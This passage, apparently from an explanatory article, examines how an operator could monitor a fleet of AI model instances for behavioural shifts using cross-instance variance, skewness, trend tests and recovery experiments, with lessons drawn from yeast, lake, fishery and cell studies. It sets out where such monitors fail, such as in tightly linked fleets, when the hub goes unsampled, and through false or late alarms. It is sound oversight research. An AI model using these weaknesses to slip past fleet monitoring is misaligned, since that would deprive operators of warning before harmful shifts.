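Recomputing V without the tail is also useful, provided that the operator removes the same share of values from the earlier snapshot, because dropping the top 5% of normally distributed values lowers their variance by 19%. If the trimmed V has not grown since the earlier snapshot, the increase in the full V came from a few instances. If the trimmed V has grown, the rest of the fleet has spread out too, as it would with slowing down across unlinked instances.

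A changed minority can still be the start of a wider shift. Some instances may have changed early because they were closer to their own tipping points, or one may have changed and others copied it. Skewness cannot show whether the change can spread. The earlier test on isolated copies can show this if it uses the changed instances' work instead of a planted violation.

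## Setting an alarm and estimating its errors

An operator who has computed V and the skewness must still decide how large a change should set off an alarm. A low threshold will produce repeated false alarms from random variation, but if the threshold is too high, the fleet may shift before the alarm goes off. The choice depends on how much both statistics vary when nothing has changed.

### How far chance moves a snapshot

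For N unlinked instances with normally distributed scores, the relative error of V (its standard deviation divided by its expected value) is √(2/(N − 1)), and the standard deviation of the skewness is about √(6/N). These are 14% and 0.24 with 100 instances, and 8% and 0.14 with 300.

An alarm usually compares V in two snapshots, and both estimates contain errors. With 100 instances in each snapshot, chance alone makes the second estimate at least 39% larger than the first in 5% of comparisons. An alarm set at 39% detects a real 50% rise in V about 64% of the time and a real doubling about 96% of the time. With 300 instances in each snapshot, the threshold for the same 5% false-alarm rate falls to 21%, and the alarm detects a 50% rise 97% of the time.

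These figures also determine how early the warning comes. Near a saddle-node, V has grown by half once the driver is 56% of the way to the tipping point, and has doubled by 75%. If the driver moves steadily and takes a year to get there, an operator with 100 unlinked instances can rely on the alarm only in the last three months.

Unusually large deviations make V less precise. Bandara and colleagues give a general formula for its sampling error, which for a large fleet is close to

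relative error = √((g₂ − 1) / N)

where g₂ is the kurtosis, 3 for a normal distribution. If g₂ is 6, the error with 100 instances is 22%, and the alarm with the 39% threshold goes off by chance in roughly 15% of comparisons instead of 5%.

### When more instances stop helping

Links between instances can make V far less precise than these formulas suggest. The spread of a fleet is made up of N − 1 independent patterns of movement. If pattern k has variance cₖ, Masuda's result for the sampling error of V becomes

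relative error = √(2 Σₖ cₖ²) / Σₖ cₖ

With equal variances, the relative error is √(2/(N − 1)), as before. If one pattern dominates, its cₖ cancels and the relative error is √2, or 141%, for any fleet size. All the instances then move in fixed proportion to the single random amplitude γ, so measuring more instances only repeats the measurement of γ.

The table applies the formula to the four fleets whose V was calculated earlier.

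| Fleet | Error of V at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.1 | As λ reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| All linked to all | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Ring | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Hub with 100 spokes | 14% | 15% | 141% |

When every instance is linked to every other, V stays precise only because it excludes the critical pattern. In the ring, a few slow patterns come to dominate, and at the tipping point an estimate of V from 100 instances is about as precise as one from six unlinked instances. In the hub fleet, V becomes imprecise just as it finally starts to grow.

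When the error is 141%, V is more likely to be too low than too high. In the limit, V is its expected value multiplied by the square of a standard normal variable, so about 68% of snapshots give a V below the expected value, and a quarter give less than a tenth of it. In the hub fleet at λ = 0.001, the expected V is 2.5σ², but a quarter of snapshots would give less than about 0.7σ², not far above the 0.5σ² of a healthy fleet. A low V in one snapshot is therefore weak evidence that a tightly linked fleet is safe.

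Averaging k snapshots reduces the error to √(2/k), so an error of 20% takes 50 snapshots. These must be about 3/λ time units apart to be nearly independent, so the method again needs the long record that a single snapshot was supposed to replace. Separate groups help more, because each has its own amplitude. The variance across 10 unlinked group averages has an error of 47%, which falls to 14% with 100 groups.

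Masuda proves the √2 limit for tipping points at which a single pattern slows down. Near a Hopf bifurcation, where the slow movement has two dimensions, the limit lies between 1 and √2. As with the limit for skewness, a real fleet might jump before it gets close enough to the tipping point for the limit to apply.

### Measuring only part of the fleet

Measuring only a fifth of the instances multiplies the sampling error of V by about 2.2 (√5). For a fleet of 300, the error rises from 8% to 18%. But in simulations by Bandara and colleagues, leaving out 80% of the units did little harm. They tried eight ways of choosing the remaining units, such as taking those with the highest or lowest baselines, and none did much better than choosing at random.

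They suggest that sampling error mattered little because they judged the trend over many snapshots, where errors in individual snapshots partly cancel out. An operator who compares only two snapshots does not get this benefit.

A random fifth can also miss an essential instance. In the hub fleet, it leaves out the hub four times out of five. The spokes all move equally in the critical pattern, so without the hub the pattern disappears from V. An operator should always include orchestrators and other heavily connected instances, and choose the rest at random.

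### Testing for a trend

With several snapshots, an operator can test whether V is rising across them. The usual measure is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of snapshots. If nothing has changed and the snapshots are independent, four values of V will be in rising order one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. Three snapshots can't reach the usual 5% level, because three values will be in rising order by chance one time in six.

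The standard test of τ assumes that the values are independent, which is often untrue. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings criticise its use on records over time. Researchers usually compute the variance in a moving window, and neighbouring windows share most of their data. As a result, any large enough data set gives a significant result, whether or not there is a warning. Separate snapshots share no data, but two taken close together still reflect many of the same disturbances, and more so as recovery slows.

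A high τ doesn't distinguish a steady rise from an accelerating one, which is what slowing down should produce. Bandara and colleagues therefore also used the *sup-F test*. It divides the series at some point and fits one straight line to each part. If R₁ is the sum of squared errors for a single line through all q snapshots, and R₂ the sum for the two separate lines, then

F = [(R₁ − R₂)/2] / [R₂/(q − 4)]

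The test tries every permitted dividing point and keeps the largest F. Each part needs at least four snapshots, so the series needs at least eight. The test then compares its largest F with the largest F from each of 2,000 simulated series of pure noise. Bandara and colleagues counted a success if fewer than 5% of the noise series had an F at least as large, the first line did not slope down, and the second line was steeper than the first.

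This version tests a complete series in retrospect. An operator would instead repeat the test after each new snapshot, which makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The sequential version corrects for this by running the entire monitoring procedure on each noise series and recording the highest F. The alarm threshold is the value that only 5% of those maxima exceed.

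Using the variance of differences from the baseline, the looking-back test succeeded on at least 85% of the 40 networks in eight of the ten conditions, and on 60% in the worst. Using the raw variance, it never succeeded on more than 20% of the networks when declining coupling drove the collapse. The sequential test gave similar results. The hardest cases were a growing epidemic and units with two stable states under rising stress.

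The alarms based on the baseline-referenced variance typically came while a large part of the driver's range remained. But Bandara and colleagues averaged this lead only over networks where a valid alarm occurred, and they measured it in driver values, not time. Their series were also long. In five networks that Masuda simulated with the same protocol, between 78 and 95 snapshots preceded the first tip. At one snapshot a week, collecting 80 would take about a year and a half.

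The 5% false-alarm rate also applies only to series that follow a straight line with independent noise of constant size, whereas the chance error of V grows with V. All the simulated systems were heading for a tipping point, so the tests do not show how often a harmless change would set off the alarm. A long enough series from the earlier example, in which two halves of a fleet drift at different speeds, would set off the sup-F alarm even though λ never changes.

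### False alarms and base rates

Ordinary growth can easily push V past the thresholds above. If a heavier workload brings more varied requests and raises σ by 10%, V rises by 21%, which is the threshold for 300 instances. If 10% of the fleet starts serving new customers whose instances normally score two standard deviations higher, V rises by 36%. Yu and Liang write that seasonal cycles and differences between sensors can also hide or imitate a real loss of stability.

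An operator can prevent some of these false alarms by computing V only for customers present in both snapshots. A smooth crossover is harder to rule out, because recovery does slow down.

Even an alarm with a low false-alarm rate is usually wrong if shifts are rare. Suppose that 2% of months come shortly before a shift. The alarm for 100 instances goes off in 64% of those months and in 5% of the others. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

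0.02 × 0.64 / (0.02 × 0.64 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 21%

A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, raises this to 43%. But the alarm then detects only 37% of real 50% rises.

The better threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Boettiger and colleagues point out that many false alarms may be acceptable if a missed shift would cause far greater losses. If 21% of alarms are real, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when the response reliably prevents the shift and causes less than about a fifth of the losses the shift would. The alarm can therefore be more sensitive if the first response is minor, such as a further test, than if it is disruptive, such as shutting down the fleet.

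The operator also needs an accurate estimate of the error rates, which past incidents alone can't provide. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations still collapsed by chance. Before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation rose more often than in otherwise identical populations.

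A population collapses by chance only when a quick series of random changes pushes it in the wrong direction. Those changes raise the variance and autocorrelation in the last part of the record, even though the population's tendency to return to normal hasn't weakened. The title refers to a courtroom error in which a prosecutor mistakes the small chance that an innocent person fits a description for the chance that a person who fits it is innocent.

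An operator who tests an alarm only on logs from fleets that shifted would make the same kind of mistake. Some of those shifts could have been chance jumps, and the logs would contain no quiet periods in which to count false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings note that experiments with replicates avoid the problem, and an operator can create replicates by running copies of a fleet.

### Alarms that come too late

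An alarm can also be correct but come too late to be useful. Fernández and Fort (2009), in *Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model*, simulated a grazed species on a grid whose cells could support different amounts of biomass, with some biomass spreading between neighbouring cells. As grazing increased, the variance across cells peaked about 110 time steps earlier than the variance over time of the grid's average biomass. But the average biomass had already fallen by almost 50% when the variance across cells peaked.

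The peak probably came so late because it reflected cells that had already collapsed. The main simulations had no random disturbances during a run, so the spread came from differences between cells. As in a partial rollout, this spread is largest when about half of the units have switched. The peak was easy to see, even in a sample of nine cells, but it mostly detected the collapse.

Fernández and Fort then tested whether stopping the increase in grazing at the peak would help. With little spread between cells, the average stabilised at an intermediate level. With five times as much spread, the collapse continued unless they stopped the increase before the peak. By analogy, a fleet whose instances influence each other strongly would need a response before V peaks.

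De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a way to account for lateness when scoring alarms. They studied single responses in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself, and marked the *onset*, the first token (word or word fragment) of the first loop. They set each alarm's threshold so that it went off in at most 5% of healthy responses in one data set. They then checked, on new responses, whether the first alarm came before or after the onset.

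A rule that looked only at a response's length separated stuck from healthy responses almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998 for all three models. But it went off only when the response reached its maximum length, so it never gave a warning. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity also separated the responses almost perfectly, yet the timing of their alarms differed greatly:

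| Model | Failures detected | First alarm before the onset | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The column for random alarms provides a baseline, because an alarm that goes off at random will sometimes precede a failure, especially one that starts late. The share of alarms before the onset leaves out failures that caused no alarm, so readers need the detection rate too.

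An alarm threshold can keep false alarms rare on new kinds of work even when it gives early warning less often. On prompts from sources not used in training, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1%, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. A fleet operator who starts a new kind of work would therefore need to recheck the lead time as well as the number of false alarms.

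To score a fleet alarm this way, the operator has to define the onset in advance, for example as the first moment when 5% of instances have changed their behaviour and not changed back. The useful lead is the time from the alarm to the onset, minus the time needed to confirm the alarm and respond. With weekly snapshots, a three-day confirmation test and a two-day response, a warning sign that appears just after a snapshot must appear at least 12 days before the onset.

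### Setting the threshold on runs that do not tip

The procedure below combines these methods, though nobody appears to have published a test of it on a fleet. The operator first runs copies of the fleet, including the links between instances and their shared files, under conditions that do not cause a shift. Each run should have the same number and spacing of snapshots as the real monitoring. Some runs should include harmless changes, such as a growing workload, new customers or a partial rollout, because a threshold set from quiet runs alone would not allow for them.

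The operator applies the complete alarm procedure to every run, records the highest value the statistic reaches in each, and sets the threshold so that only 5% of runs exceed it. With 100 runs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. With 1,000 runs, the range narrows to between about 4% and 6%. The operator then checks the threshold on a second set of runs that were not used to set it, and measures the detection rate and the lead on runs in which the driver does push the copies over a tipping point.

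If 1,000 runs of real copies cost too much, equations fitted to a smaller number of runs can simulate the rest. In their paper on detection limits, Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to the same record, one with constant stability and one that approaches a saddle-node. They simulated 500 new records from each model and computed the warning statistic for each record. The records from the constant-stability model give the false-alarm rate at any threshold, and those from the saddle-node model give the rate of missed warnings. They found that the error rates of common indicators could be severe even under favourable assumptions. The estimates also depend on the two models, so they are of little use for a shift that resembles neither.

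### Confirming an alarm

When the alarm goes off, the operator can use the earlier test, which times how fast disturbed copies recover. In one experiment that Boettiger and colleagues cite, cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached a tipping point. The operator can make two copies of each of 20 instances, give one copy in each pair a misleading document and let both continue with the same artificial work. The difference between their scores shows how much of the disturbance remains.

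Suppose the document raises the dismissal rate by 10 percentage points at first. After 5 time units, an average difference of 0.07 points remains if λ = 1 and 6.1 points if λ = 0.1. If each pair's difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average over 20 pairs has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is small enough to tell the two cases apart. Stronger random kicks (a higher σ) make the measurement noisier but don't change the average rate of return, so this test, unlike V, can distinguish them from slow recovery.

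The disturbance has to match the pattern that recovers slowly. In the fleet of 100 with every instance linked to every other, at λ = 0.1, about 1% of the disturbance remains after 5 time units if the document reaches a single instance, compared with 61% if it reaches all 100 at once. The operator therefore has to copy a whole linked group, including its shared files, and disturb all of it. If the fleet has a hub, the disturbance has to include the hub.

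Slow recovery confirms that λ is low, but a smooth crossover also lowers λ for a while. The operator can distinguish a smooth crossover from an approaching jump by raising the driver further on the copies and repeating the test at each step. If recovery speeds up again while behaviour changes gradually, the alarm was false. If recovery keeps slowing and the copies then jump to a new state, the driver value at which they jumped can be used to estimate how much further the driver can rise before the real fleet jumps too.

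## What snapshots showed before shifts in real systems

Biologists have run tests like these on living populations. Yeast works well because researchers can grow dozens of near-identical populations, push them towards collapse and find the tipping point by experiment.

### Yeast with and without links

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew yeast on sucrose. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside themselves and share the products with their neighbours, so sparse populations grow slowly. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every population to fresh food, which has the same effect as a higher death rate, and populations below a critical density died out. By starting populations at many densities, they measured the stable and unstable states at a series of dilution factors. The two states moved closer together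 as the dilution factor rose, as they do before a saddle-node bifurcation.

The researchers then let at least 46 separate populations settle at each dilution factor and followed their densities for five days. They subtracted each day's mean, so the spread they computed is V, pooled over five snapshots. The standard deviation more than doubled towards the tipping point, so V more than quadrupled. The rise became substantial at a dilution factor of about 1,000, although populations could still survive at 1,600. Disturbances also lasted longer, and the autocorrelation time rose from less than two days to more than a week. In the one-unit equation, V and this time (1/λ) grow by the same factor if the random kicks stay equally strong, and the measurements roughly agree.

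Skewness showed no systematic change, but simulations by Dai and colleagues suggested that their sample was too small to reveal one. In their model, skewness even shrank near the tipping point, because the pull toward equilibrium weakened on both sides of it.

These populations were not linked. In *Slower recovery in space before collapse of connected populations*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2013) let yeast disperse between populations. Two statistics based on fluctuations still rose before the collapse, but less than in isolated populations, possibly because dispersal evened out local differences. Masuda's theory predicts the same for links that pull instances together.

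In the connected yeast, the *recovery length* gave a stronger signal. This is the distance from a disturbed place at which populations are back to normal, and it increased substantially before the collapse.

A calculation for the earlier ring fleet shows how this could work with model instances. Suppose one instance is stuck at an abnormal value. Every other instance settles where its self-recovery balances its neighbours' influence:

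κzᵢ = 0.5(zᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ₊₁)

If each link away from the stuck instance multiplies the displacement by r, then r + 1/r = 2κ, where κ = 1 + λ. The nearest neighbour's displacement is 27% of the stuck instance's at λ = 1, 64% at λ = 0.1 and 87% at λ = 0.01. For these values of λ, displacement falls to 37% of the stuck instance's after 0.8, 2.3 and 7.1 links respectively.

To measure recovery length, an operator could corrupt one instance in a copied fleet, wait for the others to settle and measure them all once. Stronger random kicks make the estimate noisier but do not change its average, so recovery length avoids one of V's main weaknesses. However, the method requires some instances to be further than others from the corrupted one, so it does not work if every instance is linked to every other.

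The kind of stress can also affect whether a population changes abruptly or gradually. According to *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress*, yeast populations showed signs of a critical transition under heat but declined gradually in high salt. Bacteria showed such signs with some antibiotics but not others. An operator who finds a tipping point by raising the workload therefore can't assume that increasing the share of hostile inputs would also lead to one.

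Warning signs can also precede a change that isn't abrupt. In an experiment by Drake and Griffen that Boettiger and colleagues describe, water fleas received less and less food until their population died out. Variation, skewness and spatial correlation all rose beforehand, but the transition was transcritical, meaning the population shrank smoothly to zero.

### Lake experiments with a reference lake

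Field tests are harder to interpret because researchers can't create dozens of identical lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts: A Whole-Ecosystem Experiment* describes how a team added large predatory fish to one lake over three years and left the lake next to it alone. In the stocked lake, predators replaced small prey fish as the dominant group in the food web.

*Early warnings of regime shifts: evaluation of spatial indicators* (Cline, Seekell and colleagues, 2014) analysed daily catches of prey fish from traps around the shore. The variance across traps rose as early as a year before the shift. The variation also moved to lower spatial frequencies, meaning that areas of high and low catches came to span longer stretches of shore. Neither change appeared in the reference lake.

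In an earlier conference abstract, *Spatial early warning signals discerned from prey fish behavior*, Cline, Seekell and colleagues (2012) attributed the signals partly to changes in behaviour. The predators drove small fish from open water to refuges near the shore, and the team had expected this to amplify the variation. Part of the signal was therefore a direct response to the driver. The signal was still useful in this lake, but an operator can't count on the instances in a fleet to respond as visibly.

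The abstract also reported warnings from skewness and autocorrelation, which are absent from the 2014 paper's abstract. The shift to low frequencies is a signal in both versions, and in the earlier one it was more powerful than the other signals. The closest equivalent to this shift in a fleet would be variation between groups of linked instances, which the coarse-graining method measures.

A second experiment in the same two lakes produced a bloom of cyanobacteria, the microbes that turn nutrient-rich lakes green. According to the LTER Network, a group of long-term ecological research sites, researchers added nutrients to Peter Lake and kept nearby Paul Lake as a control. They mapped cyanobacteria concentrations across the surface with a moving sensor. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017) reports that the expected changes in variance and spatial autocorrelation appeared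 before the bloom, and only in the enriched lake.

The comparison with the reference lake makes it unlikely that weather or the season caused the signals, but it gives little idea of how often false alarms would occur. Even an alarm with a 50% chance of going off falsely in each experiment would have a 25% chance of staying quiet in the reference lake both times.

### Fisheries and a savannah

Past surveys allow tests on more collapses, but without control over the cause. *Increased Spatial Variance Accompanies Reorganization of Two Continental Shelf Ecosystems* (Litzow, Urban and Laurel, 2008) used trawl surveys from the Gulf of Alaska and the Scotian Shelf in the North Atlantic to compute the ratio of cod to its prey at each location. The variance of this ratio across locations rose one year before the shift in the Gulf of Alaska and three years before the shift on the Scotian Shelf.

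Neither case is clear evidence of slowing down. The shift in the Gulf of Alaska apparently followed a sudden change in climate, and a shift with that kind of cause should give no warning of this kind. The variance may have risen after the climate had changed but before the average mix of fish had, in which case the rise was a sign of a shift already under way. On the Scotian Shelf, where the cause was persistent overfishing, the researchers could not rule out that high variance was simply a feature of the new state.

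Litzow, Mueter and Urban (2013) ran a larger test in *Rising catch variability preceded historical fisheries collapses in Alaska*, using crustacean catches from 14 fisheries, 12 of which collapsed. Each fishery covered 7 to 81 reporting areas, with an average of 42. Across the 12 collapses taken together, variability between areas rose one to four years beforehand, but skewness did not. The trend in variability differed from that in the two fisheries that didn't collapse.

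The rise was statistically significant in only four of the 12 fisheries. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, four or more would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the effect is probably real. But someone watching a single fishery would usually have missed it. An operator with one fleet of AI instances has the same problem, because they can't pool the results of 12 collapses.

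Variability also stayed high after the collapses, whereas models generally predict a temporary peak. Litzow and colleagues concluded that fishing was a likelier cause of the high variability than slowing down. Fishing may have produced the signal directly, as the predators did when fish fled from them.

Eby, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative stable states and spatial indicators of critical slowing down*, compared places in the Serengeti-Mara savannah in a single year, 2000, along gradients from grassland to woodland. Variance, skewness, correlation between neighbouring places and low-frequency variation all increased along the gradients, as their model predicted, but they did not observe a shift.

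This is the field study most like a comparison of instances under light, medium and heavy workloads. But Nijp and colleagues found that variance and skewness in the same savannah closely followed mean grass cover, so they may have added little information beyond the mean. No place tipped during the field study, so it can't show how long before a shift the signals would appear.

### Records chosen because a shift occurred

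Researchers often look for warning signs in records that end in a known collapse. Selecting records this way makes a statistic look like a better warning sign than it is, as Boettiger and Hastings showed with their simulated populations that collapsed by chance. They found the same bias in a second model, in which the population survived in both stable states.

Cutting off the end of each record doesn't solve the problem, because the misleading run of bad luck before a chance collapse has no clear beginning. An earlier cut would also remove real warnings from populations that were approaching a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings had more success fitting a model of an approaching saddle-node to each record. The fit didn't indicate a loss of stability in any of the 266 chance collapses, though they warn that the bias can affect this method too.

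Snapshots can have the same problem. Suppose one pattern dominates V, as in the hub fleet very close to its tipping point, and the fleet shifts whenever this pattern deviates by two standard deviations in the wrong direction. At that moment V is about four times its average, even if λ has not changed. A researcher who examined only fleets that shifted would find high variance before every shift. With hundreds of unlinked instances the bias is much smaller, because a chance deviation in one instance hardly affects V.

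A fair test also needs cases that did not collapse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared temperature records from inside the hives of honeybee colonies that later collapsed with records from colonies that survived.

In theory, slowing down should occur in these colonies. In the models Proverbio and colleagues examined, a colony disappears at a transcritical bifurcation when its foragers die too quickly. In simulations, the indicators reached statistical significance with 10,000 days of data. A beekeeper is more likely to have a year's worth, and the team concluded that detection needs longer and denser records than practical monitoring usually provides.

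The real hives showed trends that looked like slowing down, but these hardly distinguished colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A falling mean temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly. Temperature is an imperfect measure of a colony's strength, and the random disturbances were correlated over time, whereas theory usually assumes they are uncorrelated.

This test used records over time, so it doesn't show how V across many hives would have performed. But it sets a standard that most of the snapshot studies have not met, which is that an alarm for a fleet should separate fleets that shift from fleets that don't, and do so better than the mean does. Earlier work by Boettiger and Hastings on detection limits gives another reason to check this. When they set common statistics to give 5% false alarms, the detection rate was often also only 5%, which is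 no better than chance.

### Cells that can be measured only once

Cell biologists have to use snapshots, because measuring the activity of many genes in a cell usually destroys it. In *Cell Fate Decision as High-Dimensional Critical State Transition* (2016), Mojtahedi, Skupin and colleagues studied mouse blood cells that can develop into either red (erythroid) or myeloid cells. All the cells came from a single ancestor. The researchers gave some cells a growth factor for red cells, others a pair of growth factors for myeloid cells, and others all three. They measured the activity of 17 genes in about 1,600 cells, some before treatment and the rest one, three or six days after.

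Each cell thus had 17 values, and the researchers combined two kinds of correlation into an index:

I = (average size of the correlation between two genes) / (average correlation between two cells)

As a state becomes less stable, cells differ more from each other, so the denominator falls. Most of the extra variation follows the slowly recovering pattern, in which many genes change together, so the numerator rises.

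By day 3 the index was more than double its value in untreated cells, and it then declined. It peaked at about the time the cells began to separate into two types, so the peak alone gave little warning, although the correlations had started to change by day 1. A mixture of two cell types can also make genes look correlated. To check for this, the researchers divided the day 3 cells from the myeloid treatment into three subpopulations, and the index was high in each.

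A recovery test gave a clearer early sign. Mojtahedi and colleagues isolated the cells with the lowest levels of Sca1, a surface protein typical of undecided cells, and waited for the usual range of levels to return. This took five to six days in untreated cells and at least nine in cells treated for one day, whose Sca1 levels had not yet visibly changed. The researchers acknowledge that the treatment might have slowed recovery for other reasons.

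Other data give the index some support. Mojtahedi and colleagues found that it also rose in published measurements of developing lung cells. In a later study, *Zebrafish neuromesodermal progenitors undergo a critical state transition in vivo*, it was highest in cells that had not yet committed to becoming nerve or muscle-forming tissue. But *scTIDE* (2026) still describes early warnings in single-cell data as hard to detect because of small samples, measurement noise and differences between cells.

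An operator could compute the index by scoring each instance on several behaviours, such as dismissals, answer length and use of tools. Suppose the typical profile has a variance of 4 across behaviours, independent noise adds a variance of 1 to each score, and a slow pattern that raises half of the behaviours and lowers the others adds 0.25. The table shows approximate results for this invented fleet.

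| Condition | Correlation between behaviours | Correlation between instances | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Slow pattern recovers at a quarter of its former rate | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| All random variation doubles, recovery unchanged | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The index nearly triples when recovery slows but rises by only about a quarter when all the noise doubles. It could therefore help distinguish slower recovery from greater noise, which V can't do. It would still give a false alarm if new customers changed several behaviours together. The operator should also measure the same number of instances each time, because chance alone produces an average absolute correlation of about 0.07 with 150 instances and 0.15 with 30.

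### How closely these systems resemble a fleet

| System | Units | Uniformity | Links | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated yeast | At least 46 populations per condition | High | None | Days |
| Experimental lake | Traps or sensor positions in one lake | Conditions vary around the lake | Moving fish or water | Months to years |
| Alaskan fisheries | 7 to 81 areas each | Low | Animals and boats can move between areas | Years |
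| Savannah | Many 30-metre squares | Rainfall and soil vary | Mostly between neighbours | No shift observed |
| Blood cells | About 1,600 over all conditions | Very high | Not measured | Days |
| Fleet of instances | Often hundreds | Same weights, different jobs and memories | None to very dense | Minutes to months |

The blood cells are most like a fleet of model instances, because they are similar units with the same genes, much as instances share weights. The isolated yeast populations are the better test of V itself, because the researchers knew where the tipping point was and let the populations settle before measuring them.

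The comparison between cells and AI instances has limits. The researchers added the growth factors all at once, so the cells were not responding to a slowly changing driver. They chose genes with a known role in the change, while an operator may not know which behaviours will matter, though in the lung cells, random sets of as few as 20 genes also showed the rise. Every treatment makes cells commit, so no treated cells became less stable and then recovered without changing type. The experiment therefore can't show how often the index would give a false alarm.

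The largest difference between these systems and AI fleets is in how their units are linked. Mojtahedi and colleagues treat each cell as a separate copy of the same system, like an instance in an unlinked fleet, the case where V works best. None of these studies tested a system in which every unit directly influences every other, as in a fleet that reads and writes one shared file. The connected yeast populations come closest, and even their partial links weakened the signal.

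In other respects, a fleet is easier to study than cells are. Researchers can question a copy while the original instance keeps running, and running a copied fleet repeatedly would give them many more comparison cases than one reference lake or two fisheries that did not collapse.
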